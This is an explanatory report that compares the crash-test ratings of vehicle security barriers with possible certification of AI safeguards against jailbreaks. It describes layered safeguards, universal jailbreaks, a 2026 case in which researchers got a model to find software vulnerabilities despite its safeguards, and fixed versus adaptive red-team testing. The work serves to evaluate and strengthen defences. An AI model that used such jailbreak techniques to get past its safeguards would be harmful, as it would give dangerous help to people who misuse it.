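# Crash-test certification of vehicle barriers as a model for certifying AI safeguards against jailbreaks

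## What is being compared: rated vehicle barriers and AI safeguards

A vehicle security barrier is a bollard, gate, blocker or similar structure meant to stop a vehicle used in an attack. Independent laboratories drive vehicles of known mass and speed into sample barriers and report the result as a short published code, the performance rating. The British specification PAS 68 and the international agreement IWA 14-1 used to govern these tests. The standard ISO 22343-1, whose British edition is BSI's *Security and resilience* (2023), has replaced both.

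AI developers also defend against attack. A model that can help a chemist or a security engineer can also help a poisoner or a thief, so developers add safeguards, which are measures to stop the system from giving harmful help. Outsiders have had little way to judge how well these safeguards work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, says that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms and usually compared a model only with its previous version. Without crash tests, bollard buyers would have much the same problem. The idea is therefore to borrow the barrier industry's solution, in which an independent body runs a repeatable test against a stated threat and publishes a rating.

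### Vehicle security barriers

*Introduction to vehicle borne threats*, guidance from the British protective security agency CPNI (now the National Protective Security Authority, NPSA), describes three main uses of a vehicle in terrorism: to carry a bomb, to ram people or buildings, and to bring armed attackers to the scene. A barrier keeps a vehicle bomb at a distance, which is the most important factor in limiting the damage. If a driver is aiming at pedestrians, the barrier has to stop the vehicle before it reaches them. Ramming a crowd takes little money, planning or skill, and the attacker can hire, borrow, steal or hijack the vehicle.

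A buyer cannot tell by looking whether a barrier will do any of this. The guidance reserves the term "vehicle security barrier" for a product that has earned a rating at an independent, accredited test house. An ordinary "vehicle barrier", such as one at a car park, stops only drivers who are willing to obey it. Much of a barrier's strength lies underground, in the foundation, the concrete and the soil, and poor building work can leave weaknesses that are hard to detect afterwards. CPNI warns that some rising-arm and swing-arm barriers are vulnerable to small cars even though they may stop a larger vehicle travelling at speed. The police-run advice service ProtectUK (2025) asks event organisers whether their barriers would stop a fast vehicle, would only delay one, or are just for show.

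### AI safeguards and jailbreaks

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards by what they do. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop people who would misuse the model from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective as attacks change.

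*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layers of safeguards, using a hypothetical developer. A filter (an "input classifier") first checks each request, and blocks and logs it if it looks harmful. Requests that get through go to a model trained to refuse harmful ones. A second filter then checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer. The developer also monitors accounts over time. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name. Finally, the developer pays for reports of successful attacks and retrains the model and filters on them every 24 hours. Unlike a certificate for a bollard, a certificate for an AI safeguard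 would therefore have to cover a product that can change overnight.

Developers stack these layers because they expect each of them to fail sometimes, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A safeguard that refused everything would pass any attack test but be useless, just as a wall across a road would stop attackers along with the traffic that a gate should let through.

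A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI system give help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. Minor ones get answers only to requests that are probably innocent but that the filters block as a margin of safety. Narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. Universal jailbreaks, which concern Anthropic most, unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

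Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how broad the jailbreak must be. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattack. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly, as a procedure that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out and that turns any question into an input which gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. This report uses the first definition, which a tester can check by counting successes.

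Universality matters because a serious misuse project, such as building a weapon, usually requires solving a series of problems, and a safeguard lapse that yields one answer leaves the rest unsolved. Anthropic notes in a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that when causing harm takes several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. A universal jailbreak also saves the attacker from starting again for each request, and one person can pass it to another. The barrier equivalent would be a master key to every gate from the same maker, rather than a single bollard failure.

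An episode in June 2026 showed the problem with having no agreed way to grade jailbreaks. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. The US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in that result. The government and Anthropic had no common scale for judging how serious the jailbreak was, while engineers who disagree about a bollard can at least start from its crash rating.

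### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A tester can search for jailbreaks with a fixed test battery, a set of attacks chosen before testing and used unchanged on every system, so that results are comparable. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets the system to answer. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to how the defence behaves. Such an attacker may find weaknesses that the battery omits, but the results are harder to compare, because two adaptive attackers will make different attempts and one may be more skilled than the other.

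FAR.AI's leaderboard is close to a fixed battery of tests. Its testers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and ran the same attacks on four leading models. They found no universal jailbreak for two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that a skilled attacker who learned from what worked could probably find far more ways in, and that for some models such expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The two reports are compatible because FAR.AI's result covers only the attacks it ran, on the safeguards as they stood at the time.

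### From a standard to a certificate

A buyer's trust in a rated barrier depends on several organisations with separate jobs. A standard, such as ISO 22343-1, defines the test. ISO, the international federation that publishes that standard, does not test or certify products. An independent laboratory, called a test house, carries out the crash to the published standard and writes the report. In many industries, a certification body then gives written assurance that the product meets the requirements.

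In Britain, a public authority, NPSA, does something similar for barriers by keeping a list of approved products. *Hostile Vehicle Mitigation (HVM)*, a chapter of NPSA's catalogue of security equipment, tells buyers to confirm a barrier's approval there and invites reports of false claims. An earlier version, *Hostile Vehicle Mitigation*, shows that buyers can look up the mass and speed of the test vehicle, the angle at which it struck, and the penetration distance, which is how far the vehicle travelled beyond a defined line on the barrier. The list does not show why a product is missing. Its maker may never have tested it or never have submitted it to NPSA, or it may have fallen short of the required performance.

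Accreditation is a formal check that a test house or certification body is competent and impartial, or "checking the checkers" in the phrase quoted by the Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation*. In Britain, a single not-for-profit body, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), does this and must undergo regular outside evaluation. Organisations can still sell certificates without accreditation, and the department acknowledges that British certification bodies are worried about the growing number that do. The same problem could arise in a new market for AI certificates.

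### Four kinds of assurance

According to UKAS's *Accredited conformity assessment* (2022), a test gives information about a single object at the time of testing, while certification adds assurance that processes are in place to keep the product conforming afterwards. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 to product certifiers. A crash report describes the bollard that the truck hit, while a product certificate would also cover the bollards that the factory ships next year. Strictly, then, a crash rating by itself is a test result, and "crash-test certification" is loose shorthand for the rating together with the public listing.

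For AI, *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), adopts a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. This definition, which would suit a bollard equally well, requires both independent evaluation and preset criteria.

A benchmark score can place systems on a common scale without specifying how much is enough. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, presents a score called the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety performance in normal use and under jailbreak attack. A small gap is better than a large one, but it does not necessarily make a model fit for release, because a model that is unsafe even in normal use could also have a small gap.

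A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the top claim is that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of risk. Hired attackers, called a red team, try to get a representative set of harmful requests answered, and the developer plots how many each attacker gets answered against the hours spent. A further model estimates whether that much effort would deter real offenders, who in this example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument also needs support that no attack test can supply. The red team must be more capable than the novices it stands in for, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones. The developer must also be able to correct a growing risk within a set time, one month in the example.

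For barriers, the site owner does the equivalent reasoning. CPNI tells site owners to work out which vehicles could approach, how fast and from where, before they choose a product. The test house reports what the barrier did, and the owner decides whether that is enough for the site. With an AI system, the developer chooses the safeguards, knows most about the users and decides on release, so an outside certifier would have to do some of the work that a site owner does for a barrier.

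Machine learning researchers also use the word "certified", but they mean a mathematical guarantee rather than a result from a test house. Certified robustness guarantees that, for an input x and a distance r, no altered input within distance r of x can change the system's output in the way an attacker wants. This covers every attack within that distance, including those nobody has tried. Such guarantees came first for images, where a defender can add random noise to the pixel values. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the method does not carry over directly to language because text consists of separate symbols, and there is no obvious way to add a little continuous noise to a word.

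SmoothLLM, an early defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks, randomly alters characters in the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested that assumption against two families of attack and found that success rates fell exponentially instead of dropping to zero. It therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof may be sound in either version, but its premise about how jailbreaks behave comes from experiments on known jailbreaks. "Certificate" here means a third party's statement that a product met a standard, unless the text refers to a mathematical guarantee.

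### What might carry over

No published scheme appears to apply PAS 68, IWA 14-1 or their successor to AI safeguards. The nearest match by name, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), is a specification for the safety of AI inside road vehicles. It shares only the subject of vehicles and the abbreviation "PAS" with the barrier documents. The comparison is therefore an analogy that draws on separate literatures on protective security and machine learning, and evidence that crash ratings work for bollards is not evidence that a similar rating would work for a chatbot.

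Some features of barrier certification seem applicable to AI safeguards. A standard could define the threat in advance, require an independent tester, describe a method that another laboratory could repeat, and lead to a public rating. These features might be less valuable for AI, because their value for barriers may depend partly on the kind of attack. A collision is over in moments, and the vehicle's mass and speed describe much of it. A driver who wrecks a truck usually can't try again, but a person whose request an AI system has refused can rephrase it immediately, with almost no effort, until the developer closes the account.

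BSI's barrier standard explicitly limits the rating to a single impact by a test vehicle with no human driver. It excludes slow nudging and ramming, repeated low-speed impacts, attack with tools, electrical manipulation, and any attack on the control systems that raise and lower the barrier. A patient attacker might try most of these after seeing that driving straight at the bollard would fail. For repeated ramming, CPNI points buyers to a separate test, the Vehicle Attack Delay Standard.

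## How a single-impact crash test rates a barrier

### From PAS 68 to ISO 22343-1

In 1985 the US State Department published a specification for crashing a 6,800 kg truck into perimeter barriers at about 50, 65 or 80 km/h. It set limits of 1, 6 and 15 m on how far the truck could travel past the barrier. ASTM expanded that test in its standard F2656, *Standard Test Method for Vehicle Crash Testing of Perimeter Barriers*, to suit other organisations that protect American sites.

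Britain's PAS 68 allowed for a wider range of attacks. According to Counter Terror Business' *Designing and developing effective protection*, the 2010 edition covered five vehicles, from a 1.5-tonne car to a 30-tonne truck, and seven speeds, from 16 to 112 km/h (10 to 70 mph). CPNI sponsored the standard, and the expert panel behind it included government advisers, barrier makers, installers, consultants and test-house staff.

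PAS 68 was used abroad, but Counter Terror Business' *Strong resistance to high impact attacks* explains that its use of British vehicles limited its acceptance there. CPNI therefore sponsored an international version, IWA 14-1, which came into effect in November 2013. The contributors named in ISO's *Vehicle security barriers* (2013) include test houses, the US State Department, Singapore's home affairs ministry and many companies that make barriers, so the industry helped write the test for its own products.

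ISO 22343-1 replaced both documents in September 2023, but the test changed little. ISO's *Security and resilience — Vehicle security barriers* (2023) lists the main changes as a general review of the text and figures, explicit coverage of barriers that stand on the surface, and one extra measurement of the vehicle's final reach.

Ratings under the older documents remain in use. When the British government's testing programme moved to IWA 14 at the start of 2014, products with PAS 68 ratings stayed in the official catalogue under what City Security Magazine's *Vehicle security barriers* calls "Grandfather rights". NPSA still lists PAS 68 and IWA 14 ratings beside the new one. The makers' totals in *Hostile Vehicle Mitigation* add up to 548 entries, and some of the ratings date from the 2007 edition of PAS 68. Keeping old ratings is reasonable as long as the factory still builds to the same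 drawings, because a truck of a given mass and speed hits no harder than it did in 2007. A list of jailbreaks would go out of date much faster, since attackers keep inventing new ones.

### The test, step by step

The client, who may be the barrier's maker, a government agency, an installer or a prospective buyer, commissions a test house to run the crash test. Before the crash, the test house must receive the drawings, installation instructions, material certificates and operating manual, and must know whether the barrier is a prototype or already in production. It checks the barrier against the drawings, which carry the product's name and version number. This ties the result to a tested configuration, the exact version and layout that the vehicle will hit.

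The documents must also state in advance which vehicle will hit the barrier, where, how fast and at what angle. A client can choose an easy test, but the performance rating will show that it was easy.

The file must also describe what the barrier stands on. Some barriers have a foundation designed only for them, some have a foundation that is part of their structure, and others are bolted down or stand on the surface. ISO requires details of the steel reinforcement, the strength of the concrete and the finished surface. Where soil helps to hold the barrier, the file must give the soil's grade, compaction, moisture and bearing capacity. For bollards, it must describe the whole array, because a client might test one bollard in a foundation built for three, which would give it more concrete to hold it than each of the three would have on a real street.

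The test vehicle is an ordinary commercial model with an unmodified chassis and front. The standard has ten vehicle classes, from a 1,500 kg car to a 30,000 kg four-axle truck. Testers add ballast until the vehicle reaches its class's target mass. Class N2A, the most common truck in the British catalogue's IWA 14-1 listings, has a target of 7,200 kg, of which up to 3,775 kg may be ballast. The heaviest trucks carry loose sand or soil. A client can also ask testers to use a crash dummy to assess injuries to occupants, and to check whether an intruder on foot could get through the wreckage.

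The test vehicle has no driver. It carries just enough fuel to run the engine, which keeps the power steering and brakes working, and it must be moving freely before it hits the barrier. Under PAS 68, testers measured its speed no more than 8 m before impact, according to *Hostile Vehicle Mitigation Products*, a guide from PSSA, the British trade association for perimeter security. Most tests are head-on, at 90 degrees, though vehicles hit some fences at 45 degrees.

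ISO accepts three outcomes. The barrier may stop the vehicle at the line, deflect it so that it stays on the unprotected side, or stop it beyond the line. In the last case, the crash must also leave the vehicle unable to continue under its own power because it is wrecked, entangled or lifted off the ground. The barrier gets no rating if the vehicle travels more than 25 m past the line.

Before the crash, testers mark a line on the ground directly below the foremost part of the structure that is meant to take the impact. The reference point on the vehicle is the base of the windscreen for a car and the front edge of the load bed for a truck. The penetration distance is the furthest this point travels past the line, measured at right angles to it. If the front edge of a truck's load bed goes 3 m past the line and rolls back to 1 m, the result is 3 m. If the vehicle spins or tips through 90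 degrees or more, testers instead measure to the furthest part of the load bed or, for a car or pickup, to the furthest part of the vehicle.

A truck's penetration is measured at its load bed, which starts behind the cab, so a barrier can score 0.0 m even though part of the cab has crossed the line. That score makes sense if the worry is a bomb on the load bed, but it is less useful for judging the danger to someone standing directly behind the bollard. The 2023 edition has testers also report how far the furthest part of the vehicle went, although the penetration figure still depends on the load bed.

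A draft amendment would correct a smaller problem with the same measurement. Some trucks have a sleeper cab, with space for a bed behind the seats, which puts the load bed further back, so the same crash would produce a shorter penetration distance. ISO's *Security and resilience — Vehicle security barriers* (2026) proposes adding 0.4 m to the result for these trucks, and the rating code would include the addition. The report would have to state the cab type, and testers should not use trucks with cabs longer than 2.4 m. ISO closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026.

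Testers also record the position of any major debris and its distance past the line. Major debris is any piece of the barrier, vehicle or ballast that weighs at least 2 kg and comes off completely. The test house then writes a report covering the conditions before the crash, the impact and the measurements afterwards, and summarises the main results in a code.

### How to read a rating

The table decodes two ratings, PSSA's example of a PAS 68 code and the IWA 14-1 rating of a retractable bollard made by Heald. The bollard's rating is listed in CPNI's *HVM*, a page of the British catalogue.

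| Element | V/7500(N2)/48/90:2.4/7.9 | V/7200[N2A]/64/90:1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | V: a real vehicle hit the barrier | V: a real vehicle hit the barrier |
| Vehicle mass | 7,500 kg | 7,200 kg |
| Vehicle class | N2: goods vehicle with a maximum mass above 3.5 and up to 12 tonnes | N2A: European type of 7.5-tonne truck |
| Speed | 48 km/h (30 mph) | 64 km/h (40 mph) |
| Angle | 90 degrees, head-on | 90 degrees, head-on |
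| Penetration | 2.4 m past the original position of the barrier's rear face | 1.3 m past the barrier's front face |
| Major debris | 7.9 m past the original position of the rear face | Not part of the code |

In a barrier's rating, the part before the colon describes the attack and the part after it describes the result. The only pass mark is the 25 m limit. One modular barrier in the British catalogue is rated V/7200[N3C]/48/90:19.2, which means the truck travelled 19.2 m, about twice its own length, after hitting the barrier. Such a barrier could protect a building set well back from the road but would be a poor choice for the edge of a crowded pavement.

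Buyers do not always read the code so carefully. Counter Terror Business complained in 2014 that many buyers had treated PAS 68 as a complete specification and ignored safety, operation and environmental protection, while suppliers had used it as a "badge" to show that a product had been crash-tested. Buyers learn very little from "tested to PAS 68" without the numbers, because the phrase could refer to a car at 16 km/h or a 30-tonne truck at 80 km/h.

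Anyone can now compare these codes in the catalogue. PSSA describes a more restrictive arrangement for products on CPNI's list, in which makers could say whether CPNI had approved a product but could not disclose details of the test or its result. Anyone who needed those had to ask CPNI. Some secrecy is understandable, since an attacker could use a list of what each barrier can stop to choose a truck large enough to break through.

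### Energy, and why it is not enough

A moving vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

With mass in kilograms and speed in metres per second, the result is in joules. A 7,500 kg truck at 48 km/h is moving at 13.3 m/s, so it carries ½ × 7,500 × 13.3², or about 0.67 million joules (MJ). At 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, it carries about 1.85 MJ. Raising the speed by two thirds almost triples the energy. The truck that hit Heald's bollard, at 7,200 kg and 64 km/h, carried about 1.14 MJ.

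Crash ratings are useful in large part because this formula lets an engineer rank attacks by severity without testing each one. If a bollard stops a certain truck at 80 km/h, it should normally stop the same truck at 48 km/h. A site owner who adds bends to the approach road can calculate how much the lower speed reduces the impact energy.

Energy alone would still be a poor rating. A 1,500 kg car at 112 km/h carries about 0.73 MJ, slightly more than the 7,500 kg truck at 48 km/h, but the two would strike a barrier at different heights and crumple in different ways. Even vehicles with the same mass and speed, and therefore the same energy, can differ. The vehicle table in ISO's draft amendment has two classes of 7,200 kg truck, N2A and N3C. The main steel rails of the N2A's chassis sit 515 mm above the ground at the front, and the N3C's sit at 700 mm, so a low barrier might hit the N2A's rails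 squarely but strike the N3C below its rails. The trucks also carry different loads. Up to half of the N2A's mass can be ballast, whereas the N3C is a bigger truck with a lighter load.

Some rising-arm barriers stop a large vehicle but not a small car. CPNI recommends that such barriers also be tested with a passenger car, however well they have performed against trucks. So even where physics provides a natural measure of an attack's strength, a weaker attack sometimes succeeds where a stronger one fails. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the energy formula. Someone certifying AI safeguards would therefore have even more reason to list the attacks tested on the certificate, and could not assume that a system that resists an elaborate jailbreak will resist a simple one.

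### How repeatable the test is

Two competent test houses should be able to run nearly the same crash, because they use the same vehicle classes, measurement points and drawings. An N2A truck must weigh within 150 kg of 7,200 kg, so differences in mass change its energy by at most about 2% in either direction. Speed needs more care because energy depends on its square, and an error of 1 km/h at 64 km/h changes the energy by about 3%.

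The vehicle's shape can vary more, so two tests with the same code can involve noticeably different trucks. An N2A truck can be about 6.1 to 9.1 m long, and its chassis rails can be up to 100 mm above or below the nominal height. N2A rails at the top of their permitted range are higher than N3C rails at the bottom of theirs. Testers need some latitude to use trucks they can buy because, according to the standard, not every type is available in every market.

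A larger uncertainty arises because a rating usually rests on one impact against one specimen. The rating code includes no margin of error. If Heald repeated its test with a new bollard and another truck, the penetration might be 1.1 m or 1.6 m instead of 1.3 m, and a single crash cannot show how much the results would vary. Soil and concrete add further variation, and CPNI publishes separate guidance on both. A difference of a few tenths of a metre between two products is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

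Testers rate a barrier on a single impact largely because of cost. Each crash destroys a barrier and usually a vehicle, so few clients would pay for twenty. AI testers can send the same request to a model thousands of times and measure how often the safeguard fails. However, one crash can support a broader conclusion than one refused request, because engineers understand the mechanics of a steel bollard well.

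Even so, the conclusion covers only the tested arrangement. ProtectUK (2025) advises event organisers to find out how the barrier was set up in the test, how it will be set up at the event, and how the differences would affect its performance. The installer and the person responsible for the risk should review any change.

### Computer models as an alternative

PAS 68 offered a way to classify a barrier without crashing a vehicle into that particular product. BSI's *Specification for vehicle security barriers* (2007) had three methods of assessment. BSI's *PAS 68 Impact test specifications for vehicle security barriers* describes two, the vehicle impact method and a "design method". The design method could include finite element analysis, a computer technique that divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates how each deforms and pushes on its neighbours. PAS 68 allowed this analysis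 only if test data validated the computer model.

Counter Terror Business describes how CPNI and the test house MIRA built such models for the full set of PAS 68 vehicles. They took real vehicles apart to measure and weigh the components, and used MIRA's data on how the materials behave. They then compared the models with crashes into a rigid bollard and into a flat wall fitted with force sensors. Kerb-strike tests helped them reproduce how the suspension and tyres respond. The models were meant to save money during development by letting a designer try several versions of a barrier on a computer and crash a truck into only the most promising one.

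A model can also cover speeds and angles that no one has tested, but it may leave out whatever causes a failure, such as a weld that cracks earlier than expected. If a model matches a crash test against a rigid bollard, that is good evidence that it represents the truck accurately, but weaker evidence that it can predict how a new kind of barrier that bends or slides will behave. CPNI is similarly cautious about arm barriers and advises owners not to modify one until a vehicle impact test has confirmed that the modified design works.

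Models have a smaller role in the current standard, ISO 22343. Part 1 bases its rating on a physical impact, and the design method is in Part 2, which gives guidance on choosing, installing and using barriers.

### Why ratings under different standards do not match

According to a maker's summary of CPNI guidance on the trade site External Works Index, buyers should not compare PAS 68 and IWA 14-1 codes directly, even though they look very similar. The most important difference is that PAS 68 measures penetration from the rear face of the barrier and IWA 14-1 measures it from the front. If a truck hits a road blocker 1 m deep and its load bed comes to rest level with the back of the blocker, the penetration is 0 under PAS 68 and 1.0 m under IWA 14-1.

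The newer method, which measures from the front face, is fairer for a buyer comparing different types of barrier. Measuring from the rear favours a deep blocker over a slim bollard, because the vehicle can travel the blocker's whole depth before measurement begins. PSSA also makes this argument for measuring from the front.

The usual truck weighs 7,500 kg under PAS 68 and 7,200 kg under IWA 14-1, so at equal speed the older PAS 68 test involves about 4% more energy. PAS 68 includes the spread of debris in the rating, while IWA 14-1 records it only in the test report. IWA 14-1 also distinguishes rigid from non-rigid ground installations, but PAS 68 does not define an installation configuration.

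An old rating can still be correct, but converting it would require knowing the barrier's depth, the details of the vehicle and the state of the ground, and the short code contains only some of that. The full test report might allow a rough comparison. Similarly, two AI certification schemes could both publish an attack success rate, but their figures should not be ranked against each other if the schemes counted successes differently or started from different sets of harmful requests.

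### What the standard leaves out

The full list of exclusions in ISO's standard covers the performance of the barrier and its control equipment against:

- a vehicle that encroaches at low speed
- nudging and ramming at low speed
- the blast from an explosion
- gunfire and other ballistic impact
- manual attack with the help of a vehicle, in the form of several slow impacts
- manual attack with tools
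- electrical manipulation
- any kind of attack on the control systems

The standard also gives no guidance on designing a barrier or judging whether one suits a site's daily operation, and it does not cover other methods of impact testing. For manual attack, a note refers readers to LPS 1175, a standard that grades products by the tools and time available to an attacker.

In 2013, ISO's exclusions were blast, ballistic impact, attack with tools, and electrical manipulation or attack on the access control system. The 2023 edition added the slow-speed attacks by name. The crash test had always involved a single impact, so the addition mostly made an existing limit clearer.

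These exclusions cover much of what an attacker might do. Counter Terror Business reports that CPNI advised sites to consider five styles of vehicle attack. An attacker can park a vehicle bomb nearby, slip through a gap or follow an authorised vehicle in, ram the barrier, deceive the guards, or force a guard or a legitimate driver to cooperate. The crash rating addresses only ramming. Even a highly rated gate offers no resistance once a guard has opened it, which is why CPNI preferred fixed barriers wherever a site could do without an entrance.

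A single-impact test is a limited measure even of resistance to ramming, because a vehicle can ram a barrier repeatedly. PSSA reports that in CPNI's trials, some barriers with PAS 68 or IWA 14-1 ratings struggled to withstand repeated nudging and ramming for an acceptable time, although they might have stopped a single impact from a larger vehicle. ProtectUK therefore advises that a temporary barrier should have passed both a high-speed impact test and a separate test of repeated ramming.

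## How products are tested against attackers who persist or choose their method

### A separate test for repeated ramming

A driver whose vehicle still runs after hitting a barrier can reverse and hit it again, or push until something gives way. CPNI's Vehicle Attack Delay Standard (VADS) tests barriers against this kind of attack. In CPNI's VADS trials, some barriers with PAS 68 or IWA 14-1 ratings struggled against repeated ramming. According to PSSA, CPNI then wrote guidance on rising-arm and swing-arm barriers. PSSA does not say how many barriers CPNI tested or how long each one lasted, so it is unclear how common the weakness is.

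The result is plausible because a barrier that stands on the road surface may stop a truck partly by sliding, and it can slide again at the next push. A hinge or locking pin may bend at the first blow and break at the third. The ISO (2023) crash standard does not cover slow ramming, so a maker can design for one heavy impact and give little thought to what happens afterwards.

In a VADS test, a vehicle, typically a 4x4 or a truck, rams the barrier repeatedly, and the result depends on how long the barrier keeps it out. *Hostile Vehicle Mitigation Considerations for Temporary Vehicle Security Barriers* (2025), by NPSA and the police's National Counter Terrorism Security Office, sets out the scale. A barrier that holds for at least 30 seconds earns a 30-second rating, one that holds for at least 60 seconds earns a 60-second rating, and one that holds for less than 30 seconds fails.

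A delay helps only if someone can use it. Thirty seconds might let a crowd scatter, or let armed officers already on the site reach the vehicle, but it would do little for a site whose nearest officers are five minutes away. A site owner therefore has to know the likely response time before a VADS rating is much use, just as they have to know the approach speed before choosing a crash rating.

CPNI developed VADS mainly for the typically light barriers used at temporary events. VADS also covers permanent products where the agency sees a need, and the rated ones NPSA lists include a roller shutter door and a piece of street seating.

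Only NPSA can grant VADS approval, and its decision is final. A maker first sends a description, pictures and any existing crash ratings. If NPSA agrees to a test, it takes place at the test house HORIBA MIRA. Having one authority and one test house should help to keep the results comparable, but a maker who disagrees with a decision cannot seek VADS approval elsewhere. NPSA has publicly thanked the companies whose products failed, without naming them or saying how many there were. Buyers therefore know that products can fail, but cannot tell how demanding the test is.

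A VADS rating does not replace a crash rating, because a barrier that holds off a 4x4 for a minute may give way to a truck at 64 km/h. NPSA and NaCTSO therefore want temporary barriers to have both ratings, and want the organiser to deploy them in the layout that was rated for both. The layout matters because makers sell temporary barriers as sets of linked units, and the number of units can affect how they behave. NPSA's list has one entry for Marshalls' GateKeeper Concrete barrier in rows of four, five or seven units and another for a row of nine. If a barrier passed the crash test in one layout and the ramming test in another, nobody has shown that either layout would pass both tests.

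NPSA's entry rules slightly complicate this advice. If a product already has a PAS 68 or IWA 14-1 rating, NPSA accepts it for VADS testing only when it judges the product vulnerable to repeated ramming. A barrier may therefore lack a VADS rating because NPSA thought it too solid to need the test. According to NPSA and NaCTSO, many temporary barriers hold both kinds of rating. In 2025 NPSA merged its two lists so that buyers can see all of a product's results in one place.

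VADS tests against an attacker who is persistent but has only one method. It does not cover someone who gets out of the vehicle with a power saw. Another British standard covers that attacker for doors, fences and gates.

### LPS 1175: a limited toolkit and a free choice of method

*LPS 1175* (2020), a standard from the British testing and certification company BRE Global, rates how long a product resists people trying to force their way through it. It covers doors, shutters, windows, walls, fences, gates, turnstiles, key safes and other products. A rating consists of a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, stands for a set of tools and how many attackers there are. The number is the delay in minutes, which can be 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20. The 48 possible ratings run from A1 to H20.

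| Kit | Attackers | Tools per attacker | Examples of tools the kit adds | Attack it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 kg | Knife, screwdriver, pliers | Opportunist with tools that are easy to conceal |
| B | 1 | 5 kg | Claw hammer, small cordless drill | More determined opportunist |
| C | 1 | 10 kg | Crowbar, axe, gas torch | Deliberate entry to well-protected premises |
| D | 1 | 20 kg | Sledgehammer, felling axe, 12 V grinder | Experienced attempt at forced entry |
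| E | 1 | 25 kg | 18 V grinder and saws | Experienced attempt with stronger power tools |
| F | 2 | 25 kg | 36 V power tools, pickaxe | Professional attack on higher-value storage |
| G | 2 | 25 kg | Petrol chainsaw and grinder | Stronger version of a power-tool attack |
| H | 2 | 25 kg | Oxyacetylene cutter, concrete chainsaw | Extreme means, short of vehicles, firearms or explosives |

Until 2019 the standard had a single scale of eight ratings, and higher ratings meant heavier tools and, mostly, longer delays. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* explains that a buyer who wanted five minutes of delay had to pay for resistance to kit C, even if the likely intruder had only a screwdriver. International Security Expo (2021) reports that makers could not realistically meet the times BRE had set for the three highest ratings. The new grid lets a buyer choose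 the tools and the delay separately. BRE Global expects buyers who need a long delay against heavy tools to use several layers. For example, it expects a buyer who needs to hold off kit F for ten minutes to be more likely to use two F5 products, one behind the other, than a single F10 product.

Before a test, the maker must hand over the installation instructions and drawings showing every weld, lock and reinforcement. The test team studies these for weaknesses. BRE Global chooses the size of the specimen and, where a product comes in several sizes, picks those likely to be weakest. The maker installs the specimen in the weakest way the instructions allow, with the largest gaps and the fewest fixings. The team removes or disables optional extras that would strengthen the product and leaves on those that might weaken it. In a crash test, by contrast, the client can choose a favourable point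 of impact as long as the documents disclose it.

The team may then try out attacks to find out what works. For the tests that count, it must use the methods it thinks will get through in the least working time. An attack on a door succeeds if the team can pass a block through it. The block has an oval cross-section of 400 by 225 mm, roughly the space a person needs to squeeze through. For a key safe or display case, the team uses a smaller block or a copy of the object inside.

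The team attacks the product several times and can choose new tools for each attempt. It must avoid any area that an earlier attempt has weakened, and the maker supplies more specimens if the team runs out of undamaged places to attack. If any attack succeeds within the time limit, the product does not get its target rating.

### What a D10 rating involves

A product rated D10 has resisted one attacker with up to 20 kg of tools from kits A to D for ten minutes of working time. The weight limit forces the attacker to choose which tools to bring. A sledgehammer and a felling axe can weigh 4.5 kg each and a heavy forcible-entry bar 5 kg, so an attacker who takes all three at full weight has 6 kg left for a grinder, its batteries and any other tools.

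Two clocks run during the attack. One measures working time, when the attacker is using a tool on the product. The other measures the whole test, including rests, changes of tool and inspections, and has a 30-minute limit for a D10 rating. An attack ends when the attacker gets through, when either clock reaches its limit, or when the team leader decides that the method is not working.

Suppose a maker submits a steel door for D10. The team works on the lock for four minutes, gets nowhere, and stops. It then picks different tools and attacks the hinge side. The team cuts for six and a half minutes, spends four minutes resting and changing discs, then levers for another two and a quarter minutes and gets the block through. The hinge attempt took 12 minutes and 45 seconds, but only 8 minutes and 45 seconds of that was working time, so the door fails D10. The maker can strengthen the hinges and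 submit the door again, or aim for D5.

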